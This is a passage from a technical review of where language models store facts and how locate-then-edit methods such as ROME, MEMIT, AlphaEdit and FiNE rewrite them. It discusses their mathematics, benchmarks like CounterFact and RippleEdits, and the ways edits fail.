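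Niu and colleagues found the same weakness when they applied the method to grammar. They studied how BERT chooses between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" before a noun. The same neuron turned up for every noun they paired with a plural form, and switching it off made plural words less likely. But across four sets of test sentences, editing such neurons changed BERT's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. The edits also affected "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but can also come before singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". For facts, they cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

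Niu and colleagues conclude that the knowledge-neuron thesis, the idea that models recall facts from MLP weights much as from a memory, is "at best, an oversimplification". In their view, MLP neurons store patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge. The grammar experiment is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because a model could hold both facts and grammar in identifiable neurons. Someone who wants a home address removed also has little reason to care whether the weights contain knowledge of it or only a tendency to write the street after the name. A more serious problem is that changing those neurons has only a small effect on answers, so the model keeps most of its ability to produce the address.

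They also re-examined causal tracing. The two separate places that Meng and colleagues had found did not appear for grammar or for many individual facts. The average map over 1,000 facts may therefore be a poor guide to any one fact.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, questioned the assumption behind the filtering step, that different wordings of a fact share the same neurons. They located neurons separately for each wording and calculated

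consistency = neurons found for at least two wordings ÷ neurons found for any wording.

They then counted a fact as inconsistent if its score fell below a cut-off. Under all three localisation methods they tried, 42% of the facts in GPT-2 were inconsistent, as were 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. These shares depend on the cut-off, but the scores in Llama 3 were low even for facts that passed it, averaging between 0.16 and 0.19. Most of the neurons the methods found for a fact in Llama 3 therefore appeared for only one wording.

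Unreliable localisation could produce some of this disagreement, so Chen and colleagues also changed the neurons' activations. Suppressing or strengthening the neurons found for one wording strongly affected the answer to that wording. For inconsistent facts, changing the neurons found for other wordings affected it much less. They conclude that the neurons correspond to the question rather than the fact, and that attention helps select which neurons the model uses. This fits what Elhelo and colleagues found for different question formats. It also suggests that the filter used by Dai and colleagues, which discards neurons that only some wordings share, may remove not only noise but also much of what the model relies on to answer.

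The backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts can also make two tests of location disagree. Switching off a part of the model shows whether the answer depends on that part, while restoring it shows whether it is enough to bring the answer back. If two routes lead to "Seattle", restoring either one may be enough, but switching off either one may change little because the other still works. A researcher could therefore find a real location by causal tracing, disable it and still get the same answer.

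### Testing the methods against a known location

Nobody knows in advance where a model stores an ordinary fact, so it is hard to tell which localisation method comes closest. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises two benchmarks that Chang and colleagues built in 2024 to test these methods. In the first, INJ, the researchers put new information into a small set of weights they have chosen, then check whether a method finds those weights. In the second, DEL, they remove the neurons that a method picks out for a passage the model memorised in ordinary training, then measure how much of the passage the model can still reproduce.

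The benchmarks showed that localisation methods can find neurons that contribute to memorised text. Methods adapted from pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting parts it doesn't need, did well on both benchmarks. But removing the neurons for one passage often damaged the model's memory of other passages, so a method can find neurons that contribute to a passage without finding neurons that serve only that passage.

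Only INJ has a known right answer, but it may be too easy because the researchers confine the new information to a few weights, whereas ordinary training can store a fact in any of the model's weights. DEL avoids this problem by using text from ordinary training, but it tests only passages that the model reproduces word for word. A fact such as Jordan's sport, which appears in thousands of different sentences in the training text, may be spread across more weights.

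### Neurons or learned features

If one neuron serves many facts and one fact uses many neurons, it may help to look for a different unit. Gemma 2 2B has about 240,000 neurons and learned from some 2 trillion tokens of text, so it can't have a neuron for every fact. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on a model's internal states. It rewrites a vector *h* as a sum of directions from a long list,

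*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

with only a few of the *f* values above zero at any time. Each direction *d* is a feature, and ideally it stands for a single concept even if the model spreads that concept over many neurons.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features with knowledge neurons in two Gemma 2 models. Removing the most active features for a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice as much as switching off its neurons. Removing only the most active feature lowered it by about 60%, roughly three times as much as switching off a single neuron. The researchers also had a language model predict when each unit would be active, and its predictions for features had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual activations, four times the figure for neurons. Features were inactive when the input contained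 no related facts, but many neurons were still active.

Part of this advantage may come from the choice of features. The strongest ones describe the running vector after an MLP layer, which is a sum that includes contributions from every earlier layer, while a neuron supplies only one term of that sum. Features from MLP activations had a slightly smaller effect but still did better than neurons. Removing a feature also replaces the model's vector with the autoencoder's approximation of it, and errors in that approximation could lower the probability further.

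Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Researchers often used an MLP layer's combined output instead of its individual neurons' activations, and calculated scores with the kind of integrated gradients Dai and colleagues used, which can be inaccurate in deep models. Using individual neurons and a different gradient calculation, Arora and colleagues accounted for nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb form with only about 200 neurons, which is close to the number of features needed. They checked this by replacing the activations of all other neurons with their averages. Their comparison tested grammar, so it doesn't overturn the result for facts in *The Knowledge Microscope*.

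They also tested a factual question, the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. A few hundred neurons is a tiny fraction of the roughly 460,000 in the model, but it is far more than four, and Arora and colleagues admit that it is still too many for a person to interpret easily.

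Two reports from November 2026 also defend using neurons to interpret models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Goodfire switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, and short descriptions of neurons were enough to tell passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy. In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. However, average loss is a poor measure of whether a model retains rare facts, because it could forget many obscure birthdays before its loss on ordinary text rose by 2.9%.

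In a Fellows post that deals with facts more directly, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which supports the view that facts are spread out. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, and a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They conclude that a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. This is compatible with much of the criticism of knowledge neurons, which mainly disputes the idea that a few neurons hold a fact on their own.

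Anthropic's interpretability team now gives less priority to breaking models down into components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, says the team's main focus has moved to work that can help AI safety within the next 18 months. This decision about priorities doesn't favour either neurons or features.

Neurons are easier to edit than features because a neuron's key and value vectors are already in the model's weights, whereas a feature exists only in the separate autoencoder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that translating features back into weight changes is difficult and that their own method is not ideal. But a single neuron can still be used for several facts, so disabling the "John" neuron to make Llama forget the password cracker could also make it worse at saying who wrote the fourth Gospel.

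## Overwriting an outdated fact in the weights

Michael Jordan retired from basketball in 1993 and played a season of minor-league baseball the following year. To record a change like this in a trained model, a developer could fine-tune it on sentences about baseball, or calculate a weight change that makes the model retrieve "baseball" when it processes Jordan's name. Researchers call the second approach locate-then-edit. Its best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published together with causal tracing in 2022. ROME treats a fact as a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport of) and an object (basketball), and replaces the object.

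### Choosing a layer and a key

ROME always edits the same layer of a given model. In GPT-2 XL, this is layer 18 of 48, the centre of the range where MLP outputs mattered most in causal tracing. Meng and colleagues suspected that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, so they didn't search for the layer that holds Jordan's sport. When they tried edits at different layers and tokens, the edits carried over to new wordings best at layer 18 and the last token of the subject's name.

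An MLP layer's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation (again leaving out a constant term). This sum equals *Wk*, where *W* is the matrix whose columns are the value vectors and *k* is the list of activations. In work on editing, "key" means this whole list *k*, not the fixed vector that determines when a single neuron activates. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers, one for each neuron in the layer.

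To find Jordan's key, *k*∗, ROME runs the model on short texts that end with his name and records the activations at the last token. These activations depend partly on the words before the name, so ROME averages them over several texts with different random openings.

ROME uses the last token of the subject even when an earlier token matters more. When Meng and colleagues traced individual facts, they found that the model retrieved the maker of "Windows Media Player" at "Windows", not at "Player".

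### Finding a value that gives the new answer

The next step is to find an output for the layer, *v*∗, that makes the model answer "baseball". ROME replaces the MLP output at "Jordan" with a trial vector *z*, lets the model complete the sentence, and adjusts *z* by gradient descent to reduce

loss(*z*) = average of −log *P*("baseball" given *z*) + *D*(*z*).

The average covers the same sentence with different random openings, and it falls as "baseball" becomes more likely. *D* penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Michael Jordan is a", and is meant to keep Jordan a famous athlete while his sport changes. ROME adjusts the vector at most 20 times and uses the result as *v*∗, without yet changing the model's weights.

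The penalty doesn't always work. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

ROME's loss, like that of most fine-tuning, depends mainly on the model's answer. Because ROME changes only one layer, *v*∗ may outweigh what other layers contribute to "basketball" without removing it.

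### Solving for the weight change

ROME next computes a new matrix *Ŵ* that maps Jordan's key to the new value, so that *Ŵk*∗ = *v*∗. Many matrices would do this, but most would ruin the layer's output for other text, so ROME uses the one that least changes the outputs for ordinary keys.

Suppose the layer has learned to link ordinary keys *k*₁, *k*₂, … with outputs *v*₁, *v*₂, …, and that *W* does this with the smallest possible total squared error, Σ|*Wk*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ|². At the minimum, the derivative of the error with respect to *W* is zero, which gives

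*WC* = *S*, where *C* = Σ *k*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ and *S* = Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ.

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix called their outer product. *C* is the sum of the outer products of ordinary keys with themselves, so it records which activations are common and which tend to occur together.

The new matrix should minimise the same error, but with the condition *Ŵk*∗ = *v*∗. The standard way to include such a condition is a Lagrange multiplier, here an unknown vector *L*. It changes the equation to

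*ŴC* = *S* + *Lk*∗ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = *Lk*∗ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by *C*⁻¹, the inverse of *C*, gives ROME's update:

*Ŵ* = *W* + *L*(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ.

To find *L*, multiply both sides by *k*∗. The left side becomes *v*∗, and (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗ is a single number, so

*L* = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗).

The matrix *S*, which contains the old values, no longer appears, so the edit requires an estimate of *C* but not a list of everything the layer has learned. Meng and colleagues calculated this estimate from 100,000 keys that the model produced while processing Wikipedia articles, using all the words and not just names. A complete edit of GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on one graphics processor.

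The change is a single column times a single row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. For any other key *k*, it moves the layer's output by

(*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) × ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗).

The first factor is the shift that Jordan's own key receives, and the fraction is the share of that shift that *k* receives. If Kobe Bryant's key overlaps heavily with Jordan's, the output for Bryant's key will also move towards "baseball".

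### A two-dimensional example

An example with two neurons shows what *C* does. Let *W* be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Suppose there are five ordinary keys, four of them (1, 0) and one (0, 1), so *C* is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The subject's key is *k*∗ = (1, 1) and the new value is *v*∗ = (3, 1).

1. The layer currently outputs *Wk*∗ = (1, 1), so the output has to move by (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).
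2. Dividing the entries of *k*∗ by 4 and 1 gives *C*⁻¹*k*∗ = (0.25, 1).
3. The denominator is 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.25.
4. *L* is therefore (2, 0) / 1.25 = (1.6, 0).
5. The change *L*(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ has the rows (0.4, 1.6) and (0, 0).

The new matrix has the rows (1.4, 1.6) and (0, 1), and it turns (1, 1) into (3, 1) as required. The edit shifts the output for the common key (1, 0) by 0.4, from (1, 0) to (1.4, 0), and the output for the rare key (0, 1) by 1.6, from (0, 1) to (1.6, 1).

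If *C* is replaced with the identity matrix, both ordinary keys are treated as equally common. Then *C*⁻¹*k*∗ = (1, 1), the denominator is 2, *L* is (1, 0), and the change has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The edit still changes the output for *k*∗ from (1, 1) to (3, 1), but the outputs for both ordinary keys now shift by 1. Over the five occurrences of these keys, the squared shifts add up to 5, compared with 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2 with the original *C*.

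*C* therefore protects common keys more than rare ones. This is sensible for general performance, but it could harm obscure knowledge. If a little-known person's birthday depends on activations that Wikipedia text rarely produces, an edit to another fact is more likely to disturb it.

### Measuring an edit

Researchers mainly use three measures, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, explain with Jordan's supposed switch to baseball:

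- **Efficacy** is whether the edit works on the original wording. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model should now prefer "baseball" to "basketball".
- **Generalisation** is whether it works on other wordings, such as "What sport does Michael Jordan play professionally?"
- **Specificity** is whether similar subjects stay the same. The model should still answer "basketball" when someone asks what Kobe Bryant plays.

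For the original ROME experiments, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". Before editing, a model usually gives such a statement a low probability, so it can't pass the test with what it had already learned. Each statement comes with two rewordings and ten prompts about related subjects. The scores below are the percentages of prompts on which the model gave the desired answer the higher probability. They come from 7,500 statements for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights.

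| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, after ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, after ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

This was the best balance among the methods they tested in 2022, including fine-tuning. Editing the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues had proposed raised efficacy in GPT-2 XL only to 28.7%. But the scoring was lenient, because an edit counted as successful if "baseball" became more likely than "basketball", even if the model's top answer was something else.

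The edits also changed what the model wrote when it wasn't asked about the fact directly. After the edit to Pierre Curie's profession, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Both claims fit the new profession but are made up, and Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will fill in plausible details with no basis in evidence.

ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so a developer has to edit both. This is expected, because a sentence that hasn't yet mentioned the Space Needle doesn't produce its key.

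### Many facts at once

ROME can't reliably update a year's worth of outdated facts. When Meng and colleagues applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, it worked well for up to 10 facts but was getting worse by 32. Their second method, MEMIT, calculates one change for a whole batch of facts and spreads it over several layers.

Within a layer, MEMIT drops the requirement that every new key must give exactly its new value. It minimises the total squared error over old and new facts together. Let *K* be the matrix with the new keys as its columns, and let *R* contain the shift that each of them needs, *v* − *Wk*. The change is then

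Δ = *RK*ᵀ(*C*₀ + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here *C*₀ is the average outer product of ordinary keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. Meng and colleagues typically set this number to 15,000.

In the two-dimensional example, with 4 and 1 on the diagonal of *C*₀, this formula gives a change with the rows (0.22, 0.89) and (0, 0). The subject's output moves by 1.11 instead of the full 2, and the two ordinary keys shift by 0.22 and 0.89. All three shifts are 56% of ROME's, so MEMIT's edit is incomplete but disturbs the ordinary keys less. With a smaller *C*₀, the result would be closer to ROME's.

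MEMIT spreads the edit across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the running vector at the end of layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply one sixth of the gap between the current vector and this target, layer 4 to supply one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, which is meant to supply the rest. MEMIT has to measure the keys again before editing each layer because, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, an edit to one MLP layer changes the activations that every higher layer reads.

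After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for generalisation and 73.7% for specificity. ROME scored about 50% on all three, no better than choosing at random between the old and new answers. With only a few edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT, probably because it requires an exact match. Athletes' sports were among the hardest facts to change for every method that Meng and colleagues tested, and MEMIT showed some trade-off between generalisation and specificity on them.

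### Keeping the change away from other knowledge

ROME and MEMIT reduce the disturbance to ordinary keys but don't eliminate it, and small disturbances can add up over many edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) allows only weight changes that preserve the outputs for a sample of ordinary keys.

In the two-dimensional example this is impossible, because the ordinary keys use both neurons. If the ordinary keys were all (1, 0), the second neuron would be a spare direction that only the subject's key uses. A change with the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) would then move the subject's output by the full 2 and leave the output for (1, 0) unchanged.

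AlphaEdit looks for spare directions among the thousands of neurons in a real layer. It takes the sum of outer products for the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and calculates the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Each has an eigenvalue, which measures how much the sampled keys use that direction. AlphaEdit keeps the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 and builds a projection matrix *P*, which removes everything else from a key. The change is

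Δ = *RK*ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *KK*ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹.

*K*ₚ contains the keys of facts from earlier edits, so that new edits don't undo them, and the identity matrix *I* keeps the change small. The rest of the procedure is the same as in MEMIT, and Fang and colleagues describe the projection as a single extra line of code.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, made in batches of 100, AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy, 94.2% generalisation and 67.9% specificity, while MEMIT reached 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%. In GPT-J, the two methods had nearly equal efficacy, but AlphaEdit scored about 12 points higher on specificity.

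Fang and colleagues prove that an AlphaEdit edit leaves preserved knowledge untouched, but specificity in Llama 3 still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The proof applies only to the sampled keys, and it holds only approximately because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice. CounterFact measures specificity on subjects that closely resemble the edited ones, and their keys may well extend into the directions that AlphaEdit treats as unused.

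Suresh and Hariharan's *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) obtained nearly the same scores on the original models. It also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text, which none of the three measures detects, but could not establish whether the editing or the released code caused this. On Gemma 2 2B, AlphaEdit reached only 45% efficacy. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is a normalisation step after Gemma's MLP layers. This step rescales each layer's output before it is added to the residual stream, whereas AlphaEdit assumes that the output is added unchanged. The method also appeared to fail on Phi-3, but that model already scored close to 50% before editing, so the test may not have worked properly.

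Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that all three methods balance the same two errors:

*a* × (error on new facts) + *b* × (error on old facts).

MEMIT uses finite values for both *a*, the weight on fitting the new facts, and *b*, the weight on preserving the old ones. Letting *a* grow without limit forces the new facts to fit exactly, as in ROME, while doing the same with *b* keeps the old facts exactly as they were, as in AlphaEdit. The methods therefore resolve conflicts between facts differently, but they look for the facts in the same place. Liu and colleagues edit layers 4 to 8 for every fact, in both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B.

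They also derive a way to add facts one at a time that gives the same weights as adding them all in one large batch. The method keeps a running sum of the outer products of all keys so far and measures each new fact against the original weights. The result is exact for one layer, but not when an edit to one layer changes the keys of the next, as in MEMIT.

### Editing a few neurons

CounterFact checks whether editing a fact about Michael Jordan affects facts about Kobe Bryant, but not whether it affects other facts about Jordan. This gap is serious because ROME and MEMIT calculate the key from the subject's name alone. The layer receives roughly the same key at "Jordan" whether the text is about his sport or his birthplace, so it adds the new value in both cases.

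In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the occupation of the actress Jean Smart to "cello teacher" in Llama 2 7B. After the ROME edit, the model gave her birthplace as Hradec Králové in the Czech Republic, and after the MEMIT edit, as Sárvár in Hungary. After an edit with their own method, FiNE, it still gave Seattle.

FiNE chooses individual neurons for each fact. At the last token of the prompt, it gives every neuron a score,

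score = activation × (score of the old answer under vocabulary projection),

which estimates how much the neuron directly promotes the old answer. FiNE picks the highest-scoring neurons, about 20 per fact, and leaves out the last few layers because edits there made the text repetitive. It then uses gradient descent to find a vector to add to each chosen neuron's value vector, so that the model gives the new answer. In Llama 2 7B this changes about 97,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME.

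Pan and colleagues tested the methods on false statements based on Wikidata. In Llama 2, nearly every edit succeeded with FiNE, ROME and MEMIT. Other facts about the same subject were unchanged 92.6% of the time after FiNE, but only 49.1% after ROME and 45.0% after MEMIT. The text the model generated after FiNE was somewhat more repetitive.

When FiNE edited random neurons instead of the ones it had chosen, 98.9% of the edits in Llama 2 still succeeded, and other facts about the subject stayed the same 89.4% of the time. FiNE's advantage over ROME in preserving those other facts therefore seems to come mostly from changing few neurons rather than from finding the right ones. The choice of neurons did matter when the question used another name for the subject. The model then gave the new answer 89.8% of the time with the chosen neurons and 73.9% with random ones. In GPT-J, using the chosen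 neurons also raised the success rate of the edits from 85.6% to 99.8%.

Removing ROME's localisation step had less effect. In Llama 2, ROME's success rate fell from 98.7% to 96.8%, while the share of other facts that stayed the same rose from 49.1% to 62.9%. FiNE mostly picks neurons in higher layers than those ROME and MEMIT edit, yet all three methods can change the answer. So a successful edit is weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact where the edit was made.

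FiNE may also have the opposite weakness to ROME. When Pan and colleagues edited the citizenship that Llama 2 gave for the Indian actress Pooja Hegde, the top neurons promoted words such as "India" and "Indian". The model could well use the same neurons for other people from India, so the edit might also damage facts about them. The test would have revealed little of any such damage, because fewer than 1% of its prompts for unrelated knowledge were about a different subject.

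## How edited facts hold up, and how fine-tuning compares

The usual tests of an edit check whether the model prefers the new answer to the old one after a short prompt. Someone who updates a fact also wants the model to draw the right conclusions from the new version, keep it after later edits and give it in reply to an ordinary question. Edits often fail tests of these abilities. Fine-tuning, which editing researchers long treated as a weak baseline, now does better on some of these tests than methods designed for editing.

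### Tracing and the choice of layer

ROME's usual layer comes from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing finds where a model holds a fact, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing shows a strong effect for that particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and calculated

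rewrite score = (*P*after − *P*before) / (1 − *P*before),

where *P* is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises "baseball" from 0.02 to 0.97 scores 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing had located in that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

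The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mostly failed edits at the last layer. That left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing was no more useful when Hase and colleagues scored rewordings and similar subjects instead, or when they used GPT-2 XL, other facts and a different localisation method.

They also changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. Tracing didn't help much with strengthening or erasing a true fact. Its results were most clearly linked to editing success in a task they call fact forcing, in which the editor adds noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. With fine-tuning as the editing method, the tracing results explained an additional 3% of the variation in success. Nobody needs this kind of edit in practice, and even here, always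 editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Tracing placed many of the 652 facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Hase and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an edit at layer 6 can still change the answer if it outweighs what those layers add to the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing still helped by drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works best.

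Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, had more control over what their model knew because they trained a small transformer, with 31 million weights, entirely on invented facts about 120,000 subjects. Editing only some of the layers often worked better than editing all of them, but the best layers depended on the editing method and the size of the change. Activation patching, the family of methods that includes causal tracing, was of limited use for choosing which layers to edit.

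### Whether the consequences follow

Suppose a model has learned that Anna works for Volvo, and an editor changes her employer to Siemens. When asked where her employer is headquartered, the model should now answer Munich instead of Gothenburg. The city where Anna works is less certain, since Siemens has offices in many places, so a careful editor would have to supply that fact too.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such follow-on changes ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. They illustrate these with an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

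- **Logical generalisation:** Prince is now also Carminowe's sibling.
- **Compositionality I:** the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- **Compositionality II:** the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has a new sibling.
- **Subject aliasing:** so does "Prince Roger Nelson".
- **Preservation:** Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- **Relation specificity:** Prince's mother is still the same person.

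Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most of these tests. Results were better on larger models, and edits to facts about well-known people and places caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results.

MQuAKE, another 2023 benchmark, uses questions that take two, three or four steps to answer, with a fact needed at each step. Edited models could usually repeat the new fact but often failed these questions, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that results get worse with more steps. One response is to edit related facts together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that this raised MQuAKE scores over the best competing method by 6.3% for two-step questions and 15.8% for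 four-step questions, although the scoring was as lenient as CounterFact's.

The choice of layer to edit matters a good deal for questions that combine two facts. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit GPT-J and asked it questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The model has to identify the Burj Khalifa and then recall that it is in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers changed either the first fact (the tallest building is now the Eiffel Tower) or the second (the Burj Khalifa is now in Spain), and asked for a direct answer without written reasoning.

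| Layers edited | Correct two-step answers, first fact edited | Correct two-step answers, second fact edited |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

The model works out the first step in its earlier layers and the second step later. The question never names the Burj Khalifa, so at layer 5 the model has probably not identified the building yet, and an edit there that depends on the building's name has no effect. A late edit takes effect after the model has worked out the first step. Late edits also failed more often because the model often didn't give the new fact even when asked for it directly in different words. When the first fact was edited at layer 20, the model gave the new fact in response to such questions only 31.7% of the time.

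Writing the fact into six layers raised the average for two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%, but specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0% and the model's text became very repetitive. Part of the gain may also be spurious. When the second fact is the edited one, the edited answer is the right answer to the whole question, and He and colleagues found that edited models tend to give that answer whatever the question. The model correctly answered unedited questions, such as which building is the tallest, only 50.1% of the time after the six-layer edit, compared with 74.9% after an edit to layer 5.

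Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, avoided this problem by using only questions that require the edited fact as an intermediate step. A typical edit gives a person a new country of citizenship, and the question asks for that country's head of state. Shi fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, one edit at a time, on a sentence stating the new fact and six rewordings. The models then repeated the new fact at least 97% of the time, and before the edit they had already known 86–91% of the second facts the questions required. But they answered only 30% of the 213 two-step questions correctly, compared with 51–54% on the same kind of question about unedited facts.

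To find the cause, Shi looked at the running vector at the end of a phrase such as "her country of citizenship". After fine-tuning, this vector was about as far from the model's own representation of the new country as before. Shi replaced it, in the middle layers, with the vector the unedited model produces when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. On a fill-in version of the questions, accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55%. The model could therefore do the second step, but fine-tuning had trained it to output the new country without making the phrase represent that country.

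Shi's remedy, called LEGIBLE, adds a term to the fine-tuning loss:

|*h* − *e*|² / |*e*|².

Here *h* is the edited model's vector at the end of the phrase and *e* is the unedited model's vector for the new country, both at the layer where the model finishes using this information. A similar term keeps the vectors for other people from changing. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than with the models' original facts.

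AlphaEdit, which changes early MLP layers at the subject's name, reached 46–53% without any special treatment. It also preserved 93–99% of the facts it was not supposed to change, while fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B preserved only 42% of facts with the same relation. Putting a fact where the model normally retrieves facts seems to help the model use it. But when a question described the edited fact's subject instead of naming it, models edited with AlphaEdit answered correctly only 2–12% of the time, much like GPT-J after ROME's early edits.

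### Why repeated editing breaks a model

Facts go out of date, so a developer may want to keep editing the same model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, made 1,000 edits in a row to each of three models. Afterwards, the models edited with ROME or MEMIT gave the new answer to at most 0.2% of the questions. They also got almost every unrelated question wrong. In a smaller test, the researchers used MEMIT to add five batches of 20 facts to Llama 3 8B. Each new batch damaged the earlier ones, and the later batches were less successful even when first added.

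MEMIT's formula helps explain the collapse. For a single fact, the change to one layer is

Δ = *rk*ᵀ(*C*₀ + *kk*ᵀ)⁻¹,

with one key *k* and one shift *r*. *C*₀, which protects the model's original knowledge, stays the same for every edit, so nothing in the formula protects the facts from earlier edits, and the thousandth change can be as large as the first. If one edit can change the weights by at most *c*, then *t* edits can change them by up to *ct*.

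AlphaEdit adds the keys of all earlier edits to the matrix in brackets. That matrix grows roughly in proportion to the number of edits, and because the formula multiplies by its inverse, edit number *t* can change the weights by at most about *c*/*t*. The total is then at most

*c*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*t*) ≤ *c*(1 + ln *t*).

If a developer calculates one change for all *t* facts together, the sum of the *rk*ᵀ terms and the matrix in brackets both grow in proportion to *t*, so the growth cancels out and the limit stays at *c*. For 10,000 edits and *c* = 1, the three limits are 10,000, about 10 and 1. The constant *c* differs between the methods, so only the rates of growth are comparable.

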